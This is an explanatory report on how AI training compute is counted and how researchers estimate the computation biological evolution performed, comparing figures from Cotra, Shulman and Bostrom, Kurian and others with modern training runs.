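# How much computation automated search and learning require, and what limits the supply

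## How computation is counted, and the question it is meant to answer

In artificial intelligence, *compute* is the arithmetic that computers carry out to build or run a system. To build a modern language model, engineers write a procedure that tries things out and keeps what works, then run it for a long time on a very large number of chips. They don't write the rules the model uses to answer questions. Over the past decade, more arithmetic and more data have regularly produced more capable systems. This pattern makes it seem almost possible to calculate how much computation it takes to produce intelligence automatically, an old question, and whether anyone can supply that much. Biological evolution produced intelligence once without a designer, so researchers have tried to estimate the computation implicit in evolution and compare it with what computers deliver.

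This report covers two kinds of automatic procedure, search and learning. Search proposes candidates, tests them and keeps the better ones, and it needs only a score from each test. Natural selection works this way, as does a program that tries ten thousand wing shapes in a wind simulator.

Learning, in the machine-learning sense, takes a single candidate with many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and repeatedly changes them to reduce the candidate's error. The *gradient* guides these changes by giving the direction in which to change every parameter at once so that the error falls fastest. Getting the same information by testing would mean nudging each parameter separately and measuring the effect, which takes a billion tests for a model with a billion parameters. Calculus gives all billion slopes together for about as much computation as two extra tests. The method works only where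 small changes in the parameters cause small, calculable changes in the error, and evolution had no comparable method.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer holds in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. People often confuse the two, which are as different as kilometres and kilometres per hour. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten (10²³ is a 1 with 23 zeros), and an *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, but the usual convention is to count them as two. Comparing totals that use different conventions can therefore introduce a factor-of-two error.

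Language models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces about the size of a short word. *Training compute* is the total FLOP used to produce a trained model. *Inference compute* is the FLOP used whenever someone runs the trained model, including any long reasoning or repeated attempts. In an example cited in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), training the image classifier ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times the 10¹⁰ or so it needs to label a picture. Published training totals usually cover only the final version of a model. They leave out *experimental compute*, the FLOP used in the developer's trial runs, which also take chips and money.

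### Two ways to count a training run

One way is to count the operations from the design of the model. In a *dense* model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter multiplies some number, and the product goes into a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. That is the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. The training procedure then works backward through the model's layers and computes two things at each layer: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs to know. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each of these costs about as much as the forward pass did. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models.) The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP to the original 2, and the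 rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule has exceptions. In *mixtures of experts*, models that send each token through only a few of their parts, only the active parameters count. Tables that look up a word's numerical code contain parameters but do no arithmetic, which can matter in small models. For the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* adds up the computation layer by layer and gets about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rule gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ when applied to all 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens. Excluding the lookup tables removes nearly all of the difference.

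The other way is to count from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of it that a real run achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they have to wait for data. A chip cannot multiply numbers until they arrive from memory, and memory has sped up more slowly than arithmetic. When thousands of chips share a job, they also have to pass results to one another over a network.

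OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, shows both methods at work. It has about 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Now suppose that the run used 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, each with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at 25 percent utilisation (a figure that Epoch AI quotes for GPT-3), for a million seconds, or eleven and a half days:

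10⁴ × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.25 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The two formulas agree partly because the number of chips and the million seconds are convenient assumptions. But both formulas describe the same quantity, so an outsider who knows most of the terms can solve for the missing one.

That is useful now that the leading companies publish so little. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives an estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in 2026. OpenAI has disclosed only that this was its largest training run and that it used more than 100,000 GPUs (the graphics-derived chips on which most AI runs), as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the run took 100 days, which is a guess, at 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips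 would each need a peak of about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have roughly that peak, so the estimate is physically plausible.

Epoch AI gives 90 percent ranges for its estimates of training compute. The range is a factor of 3 either way when a developer has reported the main details, a factor of 10 when some are ambiguous, and a factor of about 31 when the estimate rests on credible guesses, as it does for GPT-4. Where even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute by comparing a model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. It advises leaving these estimates out of analyses of whether compute predicts test scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

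### The accounting identity

To ask what limits progress, one has to break the supply of computation into parts:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the number of arithmetic operations the money buys. *Algorithmic gain* is the factor by which better methods and data have cut the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability since a chosen reference year. If the gain since 2020 is tenfold, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today is equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP of training with 2020 methods and data, and that larger figure is its *effective compute*. The product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic gain must reach the required amount of compute, which has to be stated for the same reference year for the comparison to be valid.

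FLOP per dollar matters more than the price of a chip. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost $34,000, six times as much as the company's P100 of 2016, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and chips of this class are used in frontier training for around four years. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100 would do roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP in that time, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar of its price, excluding the cost of electricity, networking and buildings. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use up close to $700 million worth of such chips.

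The run would use up only a small part of each chip's life, however. A developer that trains for three months on chips with a four-year life can charge a sixteenth of their price to the run, but it needs access to all of them at once. A developer can make do with fewer chips by training for longer, and up to a point developers have done so. Epoch AI finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

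Training runs have a limited useful length because chips and methods keep improving while a run is under way. Suppose that a developer must fix its chips and methods on the day training begins, and that the effective speed it could buy grows exponentially at a steady rate *g* per year. A run that lasts *L* years and must end on a given date then accumulates effective computation proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), because a longer run has more time to compute but must start earlier, with worse equipment. This product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. If effective speed triples every year, *g* is about 1.1 and the best length is about eleven months. Developers can therefore gain from lengthening runs only up to a point, and Epoch AI expects that this limit could slow the growth of training compute after 2027 unless developers compensate by using more chips.

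Epoch AI has checked the physical part of the identity against recorded training runs. It estimated the trend in each factor behind training compute, multiplied the trends together, and found no statistically significant difference between the result and the trend in the recorded runs. Utilisation could be an additional factor, but only 22 of the models had figures for it, and those showed only a slight rise.

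### What a FLOP count leaves out

A FLOP on one computer is not always equivalent to a FLOP on another, and the clearest example is a difference in precision. Halving the number of bits that represent each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and the common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Epoch AI's database doesn't correct for this, so part of the historical growth in FLOP comes from the switch to less precise arithmetic. Developers have learned to train good models with low-precision numbers, which suggests that the loss is modest, but this can't be confirmed from FLOP counts alone.

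Counts of computation also leave out memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every connection. The simulation had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step, so the machine did extra arithmetic to make up for the missing storage. More often, arithmetic units sit idle while data is moved to them.

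Some computations also have steps that must happen in order. A language model writes its answer one token after another, and each token depends on those before it, so twice as many chips will not finish a single answer in half the time. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) models how arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrives) together determine how fast a model can write at a given cost per token. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in plain 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Counting only FLOP/s would therefore have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

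These omissions are serious in a comparison of two chips or two successive years, but they matter much less when the quantities differ by many orders of magnitude.

### From one second of thought to the whole of evolution

The human brain is the usual reference point at the small end. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and tried several methods for estimating the brain's computation. Carlsmith most trusts the method that starts from the brain's mechanisms. Roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, every second, and reproducing the effect of each might take between 1 and 100 FLOP, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another method scales up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or part of the visual cortex. A third sets an upper bound using the brain's energy supply and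 the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These estimates assume that one already has the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. They therefore leave out training compute, the computation used to create that software.

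| Computation | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| Human brain, one second | 10¹⁵ (plausibly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷) |
| Training GPT-1 (2018) | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human brain, thirty years | 10²⁴ (plausibly 10²² to 10²⁶) |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ |
| All nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ |

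In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is newer and about twice as high. On these figures, and if the central estimate for the brain is right, the largest runs already use around a thousand times as much computation as a brain does in thirty years.

The last row is a rough estimate, 10⁴¹ FLOP, of the computation needed to reproduce the nervous-system activity of every animal that led up to humans or lived alongside their ancestors. That is 10¹⁴ times the largest training run. At 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, it would cost about 7 × 10²² dollars, hundreds of millions of times the world's annual economic output. If building intelligence took as much computation as evolution used, today's developers would be nowhere near it. If it takes far less, the required amount may already be within reach. The question is then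 whether the limit is one of the identity's terms (money, FLOP per dollar, the gain from better methods or the length of a run) or something the identity does not contain, such as data or researchers.

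## How much computation evolution performed

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both take the evolution of human intelligence as a sign that people can build intelligent machines. Moravec compares this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Chalmers reasons that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, so human engineers can probably do the same before long.

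In this form, the argument needs no estimate of computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish a more specific version, in which engineers run an artificial evolution on a computer, with as much selection as our ancestors went through, and expect comparable results. The engineers would need enough computing power but no insight into how intelligence works. This version therefore depends on how much computation the process would require, and on the assumption that evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky.

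### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate depends on what they count. Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive today. Much of what evolution did with them is irrelevant to an engineer, whose computers run on electricity and don't need a cell's metabolism. If the important steps happened in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, only animals need to be counted.

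The step that takes the most computation in an evolutionary search is usually the *fitness evaluation*, the test of a single candidate. To test a brain, a computer would plausibly have to simulate how it develops, learns and behaves. The computation this takes depends on how many neurons the brain has, so the number of animals alone does not determine the total.

About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, a fruit fly about 100,000, and many smaller insects perhaps a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom assume that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, a deliberately high estimate, and get a total of 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply by ten to allow for all other animals and reach 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

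The next input is the work needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on the level of detail. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, for instance, consists of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane. A multicompartment model goes further and divides the neuron into many connected pieces. Shulman and Bostrom want a billion years of evolution to fit into a one-year run, so the machine must run a billion times faster than life:

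required speed = 10²⁵ neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10⁹

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, which converts each speed into a total.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
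| Multicompartment | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a mistake. Their most abstract model needs 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10³⁴ FLOP/s, a thousand times the published figure. A result of 10³¹ would require either 10²² neurons or a thousandth of an operation per neuron per second.

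The correction supports their conclusion that even a century of progress at the recent pace would not close the gap between the fastest computer and the range. They use Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and note that computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to improve tenfold. A century at that pace is fifteen orders of magnitude, which would raise the K computer's speed to 10³¹ FLOP/s. That is enough to reach the bottom of the published range, but not the bottom of the corrected one.

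The corrected totals range from 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. This spread of ten orders of magnitude comes entirely from the choice of neuron model, since Shulman and Bostrom hold the number of neurons and the length of time fixed.

### Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP

The figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP for all nervous systems over evolutionary history comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, and evolution is one of several biological comparisons that Cotra uses to guess how much training compute it might take. The calculation is short:

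10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The length of time is the roughly 600 million years since animals split from other complex life, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds before rounding. For the other two factors, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons joined by about 7,500 synapses, so 10⁴ FLOP/s is a little over one operation per synapse per second.

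Nematode worms dominate the estimate of how much computation it took to produce human intelligence. They perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and the seven billion people Cotra counts perform nearly as much, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s at 10¹⁵ each. But there were very few people for most of human history. Ten million of them would have performed 10²² FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' rate, and humans have existed for only about 300,000 of the 600 million years. On these figures, all human thought before agriculture adds up to about a millionth of the total.

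The estimate is a product, so an error in any factor changes the total by the same proportion. Time is the most certain factor, and using the unrounded figure only doubles the total. The number of worms could be ten times too high or too low. It comes from a blog post about wild animals alive today, and Cotra assumes that populations of very small animals have stayed similar over the whole period. The computation per animal could change the total most. With a Hodgkin–Huxley model of all 302 neurons, each worm would need about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s instead of 10⁴, and the total would rise to 4 × 10⁴⁵. Multicompartment models could raise it to 4 × 10⁴⁹.

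The sum also leaves out insects. Cotra's figure for a nematode works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁴ insect neurons would perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, three times as much as the worms. Including them would raise the total to about 4 × 10⁴¹, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Cotra investigated the evolutionary comparison less than the others, and elsewhere in the document puts the ancestors' rate at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, so 10⁴¹ is best read as a rough figure that could be several orders of magnitude too high or too low.

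Shulman and Bostrom's least computationally demanding model implies the same rate as Cotra's estimate, 10²⁵ FLOP per second of evolutionary time. The agreement is partly luck, because Shulman and Bostrom assume about thirty times as many neurons as Cotra does and a thirtieth as much computation for each. At this rate, the training run for GPT-6 Astra, which used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, corresponds to less than two minutes of evolution.

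### The cost of an environment

Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so simulating them would also require simulating the animal's surroundings. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra leaves this out. Sempere compares it to training AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which requires a computer to keep track of the board as well as run the player. Sempere thinks the missing computation could amount to many orders of magnitude, but it depends on how detailed a world evolution needs, which nobody knows. Sempere's low-end example is the video game Minecraft, which runs on a home computer with a peak of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Simulating the high-end example, an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere, might be far beyond current supercomputers.

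Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculate totals for these examples. Running the Minecraft computer for all 10¹⁶ seconds adds 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running the hardware behind one simulation of the global atmosphere for the same time adds 4 × 10²⁹. Both amounts are negligible next to 10⁴¹. But these figures are too favorable to Cotra, because a Minecraft computer draws the surroundings of only one player and a model of the atmosphere contains no food for animals.

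A fairer test is to ask how good a world could be simulated with as much computation as the neurons require, since doubling a total as rough as 10⁴¹ FLOP makes no real difference. Spread over Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, 10²⁵ FLOP/s provides 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, or four Minecraft computers. That could be enough for a bird or a fish. But the same square also holds 200 million nematodes, and each worm's share is only 10⁴ FLOP/s. If every nematode needed its own Minecraft computer, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

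The estimate depends heavily on how detailed the simulated surroundings of the smallest animals must be. An animal with 7,500 synapses can't take in much detail, so crude surroundings may be enough. But the animals in an ecosystem are part of one another's surroundings, so simplifying the simulation for the worms might change what evolved among the animals that ate them.

Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, pointed out that only the ratio between the computation needed for the environment and for the neurons matters. If the environment needs a tenth as much as the neurons, the difference falls within the estimate's margin of error, but if it needs ten billion times as much, the estimate is worthless. In game-playing AI, running the game and running the player have tended to take roughly the same amount of computation.

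Shulman and Bostrom considered the problem eight years before Cotra's estimate. They think a good test of an animal's abilities could plausibly take far fewer operations than simulating its brain over a whole lifetime. AI programs often work in very abstract settings, such as a world of mathematical symbols, and the best setting for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a close copy of nature. For example, an engineer could reward abstract reasoning and ignore fast reflexes. They also mention that researchers could avoid simulating physics by giving the evolving minds robot bodies in the real world. But robots act in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

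These replies are good ones for an engineer designing a search for intelligence, but they don't help estimate how much computation evolution performed, because the actual environment was not a designed test. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this difficulty when they tried to work out the simplest adequate world. They gave up after about fifteen hours, partly because any answer would have depended on speculation about what environment evolution could have managed with, rather than on the one it had.

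The most extreme approach is to simulate everything. The blogger Meandering Moose assumes 1 FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion human bodies, multiplies by a million to cover other organisms and the environment, and gets 10⁶⁰ FLOP over evolutionary history. Ahuja and Schmidt note that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that 1 FLOP per second for each atom is almost certainly far too little. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so one simulated second takes around 10¹⁵ steps.

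### DNA, energy and quantum effects

Cotra also worries that, for an ancestor with very few neurons, simulating its DNA might take more computation than simulating its nervous system. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) combines data on the mass or number of organisms with typical genome sizes, and estimates that the biosphere contains 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. Cells transcribe DNA, copying stretches of it into the related molecule RNA, at about 30 letters per second. If cells were transcribing all the DNA on Earth at once, the biosphere would perform more than 10³⁹ "nucleotide operations" per second, a hundred trillion times Cotra's rate for neurons. Over a billion years, that would come to about 5 × 10⁵⁵ operations.

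Real cells fall far short of this figure. Landenmark and colleagues say that nobody knows what share of DNA is active at a given moment; in a growing laboratory culture of *E. coli* it is about a quarter of the genes, and in nature it is probably much less. Their calculation also assumes one copying enzyme for every DNA letter, although each enzyme covers dozens of letters.

Energy also limits the rate of computation. According to Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, a copying enzyme uses roughly ten times the typical thermal energy of a molecule at each step, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. At 10³⁹ or more steps per second, the biosphere would need around 500 times the power that Earth absorbs from the Sun. Animals hold less than 1 percent of the DNA, so nearly all of this activity takes place in plants and microbes, which have no nervous systems.

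Other researchers start from energy. In an estimate that appears in *Life's Energy and Information*, the physicist Victor Gorshkov divides the power that photosynthesis captures by about 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the least energy needed to process one bit. The result is 10³⁵ bits per second for all life, assuming that living things compute as efficiently as physics allows.

Gorshkov's inputs imply that photosynthesis captures about 10¹⁴ watts. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and, on the central estimate, performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that efficiency, Cotra's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP/s would take about 0.2 percent of the power from photosynthesis, so animals could have had enough energy for it.

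Ege Erdil's estimate starts from all the energy that Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. In principle, that could power 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a year at the temperature of deep space. Erdil then lowers this figure to account for Earth's warmer surface, the many erasures that one FLOP takes, the inefficiency of real systems and the energy that evolution never used. This leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. The corrections total between ten and thirteen orders of magnitude, so the same method can give anything from 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP over that period.

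Ahuja and Schmidt use the computational efficiency of a human instead of the theoretical limit. They assume that a joule used by a person yields more computation than the average joule that reaches Earth, because most of the energy reaching Earth only warms air, water and rock. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the whole body's, a little below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses are about a thousand times lower than these bounds.

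It is hard to give these bounds much weight. Multiplying Erdil's energy budget by the brain's efficiency gives about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so the published numbers must include further reductions of more than a millionfold, which Ahuja and Schmidt don't explain. They released the report as an unpolished draft and warn that the whole conversion from energy to FLOP may be flawed.

Kurian makes two estimates that differ enormously. One covers only the neurons of animals. Kurian infers the number of neurons from the mass of carbon in animals and the share of that carbon in brains, then assumes each neuron performs 1,000 operations per second. This gives about 10²⁵ operations per second, the same rate that Cotra reaches by a different method. Kurian gives the historical total as 10⁴⁰ operations, but 10²⁵ per second for 600 million years comes to at least 10⁴¹.

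The other estimate rests on a conjecture about quantum physics. Protein fibres in animal, plant and fungal cells contain many molecules of tryptophan, which absorbs ultraviolet light. A network of these molecules can share one photon and release its energy faster than a single molecule would, an effect called superradiance. Kurian and colleagues have found evidence of it at room temperature. Kurian treats the fibres as processors that perform up to 10¹³ operations per second and assumes that every cell contains 100 of them. He concludes that animals, plants and fungi together perform 10⁴¹ operations per second and have performed at most 10⁶⁰ since Earth formed. The total is generous even for an upper bound, because 10⁴¹ operations per second over Earth's lifetime comes to about 10⁵⁸.

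The experiment examined how the fibres emit light, but did not test whether cells use the effect to process information, let alone to think. Kurian calculated that a human brain with its fibres working at full speed would need up to 100,000 watts to get rid of errors, thousands of times the power it runs on.

### Why the estimates differ

The table below lists the estimates. The entries for a Minecraft computer per nematode are simple extensions of the published figures, as are the totals for DNA and photosynthesis, which each cover a billion years.

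| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Simple simulation of nematode-like nervous systems | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | Simulation of all animal neurons, from abstract to very detailed | 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |
| Kurian, neurons only | Fastest activity of all animal neurons | 10²⁵ operations | 10⁴⁰ operations |
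| Ahuja and Schmidt | Earth's energy, converted at human efficiency | not given | at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |
| Erdil | Earth's energy, converted from the physical limit | not given | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
| Sempere's Minecraft example | One simulated world | 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| The same, for every nematode | A separate world for each worm | 5 × 10³² FLOP | 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP |
| Gorshkov | Bits that photosynthesis could pay for | 10³⁵ bits | 3 × 10⁵¹ bits |
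| Landenmark and colleagues | Letters copied if all DNA were active | 10³⁹ letters | 5 × 10⁵⁵ letters |
| Meandering Moose | One operation per atom per second | 10⁴⁴ FLOP | 10⁶⁰ FLOP |
| Kurian, all complex cells | Conjectured quantum operations | 10⁴¹ operations | 10⁶⁰ operations |

Many of these figures answer different questions. For example, a program can add two numbers, as a pocket calculator does, in one operation. Simulating the calculator's circuits as they add the numbers would take many more operations, and simulating its atoms would take more than any computer could supply, though the sum would be the same in each case.

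Cotra estimates the computation needed to do the same job as the neurons, assuming that roughly one operation per synapse per second is enough. Shulman and Bostrom's higher figures are for simulating the cells' electrical behaviour, and Meandering Moose's is a very low estimate for simulating the atoms. Gorshkov, Landenmark and Kurian count physical events, and there is no fixed way to convert a bit, a copied letter of DNA or a shared photon into FLOP.

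Of these estimates, 10⁴¹ FLOP is the most useful starting point for someone who wants to repeat evolution's search for intelligence, because they need only to get the same result. The larger figures become relevant if some of the extra detail they include matters, for instance if the branches of a neuron perform useful computation that simple models miss.

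## Whether evolution's total is an upper bound on the cost of building intelligence

Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP describes what animals' nervous systems did over evolutionary history. An engineer wants to know how much computation would be enough to build human-level intelligence. People who treat evolution's total as an upper bound on that amount rely on three premises:

- A simulation of about 10⁴¹ FLOP would reproduce the computation that mattered in evolution.
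- That much evolution usually produces human-level intelligence, so Earth was not extraordinarily lucky.
- Engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection does.

If all three are true, 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough, and the actual requirement could be anywhere below that. The choice of neuron model and simulated environment already makes the figure uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The inefficiency of natural selection could lower the requirement a great deal, and luck in Earth's history could raise it by even more.

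### Why an engineer might need far less

Some things are hard for evolution and fairly easy for people. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples. People have theories and can plan several steps ahead, whereas natural selection works on random variations of what already exists.

Natural selection also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is often not intelligence. As Shulman and Bostrom note, a better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, so it spreads only if smarter behaviour more than makes up for that. Animals that tend to die young have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, as when immune systems and parasites keep evolving in response to each other. An engineer could instead select for intelligence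 using tests that get harder in small steps.

The search is wasteful too. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and natural selection has no record of earlier failures. It can also get stuck at a *local optimum*, a design that every small change makes worse, even though a very different design would be better.

Survival is also a noisy test. A standard result in population genetics is that a new mutation giving its carriers 1 percent more offspring still has about a 98 percent chance of dying out, because its first few carriers may be unlucky. A programmer can keep a copy of a promising candidate and test it repeatedly.

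### How fast selection writes information into a genome

The physicist David MacKay built a simple model of how quickly selection can improve a genome. Each genome is a string of *G* binary digits, and an individual's fitness is the number of correct digits. In each generation, the population doubles by reproducing, and the fitter half survives.

Without sex, each child is a copy of one parent with a few mutations. Most changes to a good genome are harmful, so only a low mutation rate works, and siblings differ by only a few digits. Keeping the fitter half then adds roughly one correct digit per generation, so perfecting the genome takes on the order of *G* generations.

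With sex, a child takes each digit at random from one of its two parents. The parents differ in many places, so the children's scores spread out in proportion to √*G*, as the number of heads does in *G* coin tosses. Keeping the fitter half of the children adds about 0.3√*G* correct digits per generation at first. A population that starts with half its digits correct has nearly all of them correct after about 2.5√*G* generations.

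The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. For a genome of that size, the model needs around 200,000 generations with sexual reproduction and several billion without it.

These speeds assume that each digit adds to fitness independently. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a 2022 postscript to a 1995 paper of the same name, Worden argues that strictly additive fitness is unrealistic. Worden therefore stands by the original result that selection typically adds only a small fraction of a bit per generation to any part of an organism, even with sex. A forum summary of the dispute, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, supports the square-root rate when mating is random and many beneficial mutations are available.

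Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what chance alone would produce:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, *C* measures how much fitness varies within the population, and *k* is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Very strong selection on a single gene gains as little as one bit per unit of *C*, which is why earlier calculations gave such low limits. Weak selection can gain up to *N* bits per unit. In one of the paper's simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 weakly selected sites maintained 88 bits of information, less than a tenth of a bit per site.

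With an effective population of 10,000 and *C* of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection would fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, though Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some later reversed. If a generation is 25 years, about 240,000 generations have passed since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six million years ago. Over that period, selection could have added at most 30 kilobytes at one bit per generation, or 18 megabytes at 600 bits.

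### The cost per bit

Dividing evolution's total by the capacity of the genome gives a cost per bit:

10⁴¹ FLOP ÷ (6 × 10⁹ bits) ≈ 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP per bit

The true figure for evolution is higher, because much of the genome is more or less random and holds far less information than it has room for. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 3 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each, so its training used around 10¹¹ FLOP per stored bit, 10²⁰ times less than evolution.

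This ratio doesn't show how much of evolution's apparent waste an engineer could avoid. Suppose a lock has a 100-bit combination. If it opens only when every bit is right, guessing the combination takes around 10³⁰ tries. If it clicks whenever one more bit is right, about a hundred tries are enough, even though the combination is just as long. The computation needed to find a brain design likewise depends on whether partly correct designs already work a little better, and dividing by the length of the genome doesn't measure that.

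The two numbers also cover different things. The 10⁴¹ FLOP includes the nervous systems of every animal, while the 6 × 10⁹ bits are one species' genome, and most of that genome has nothing to do with the brain. A genome specifies how to grow a brain that then learns for decades, whereas GPT-3's parameters include what the model has already learned.

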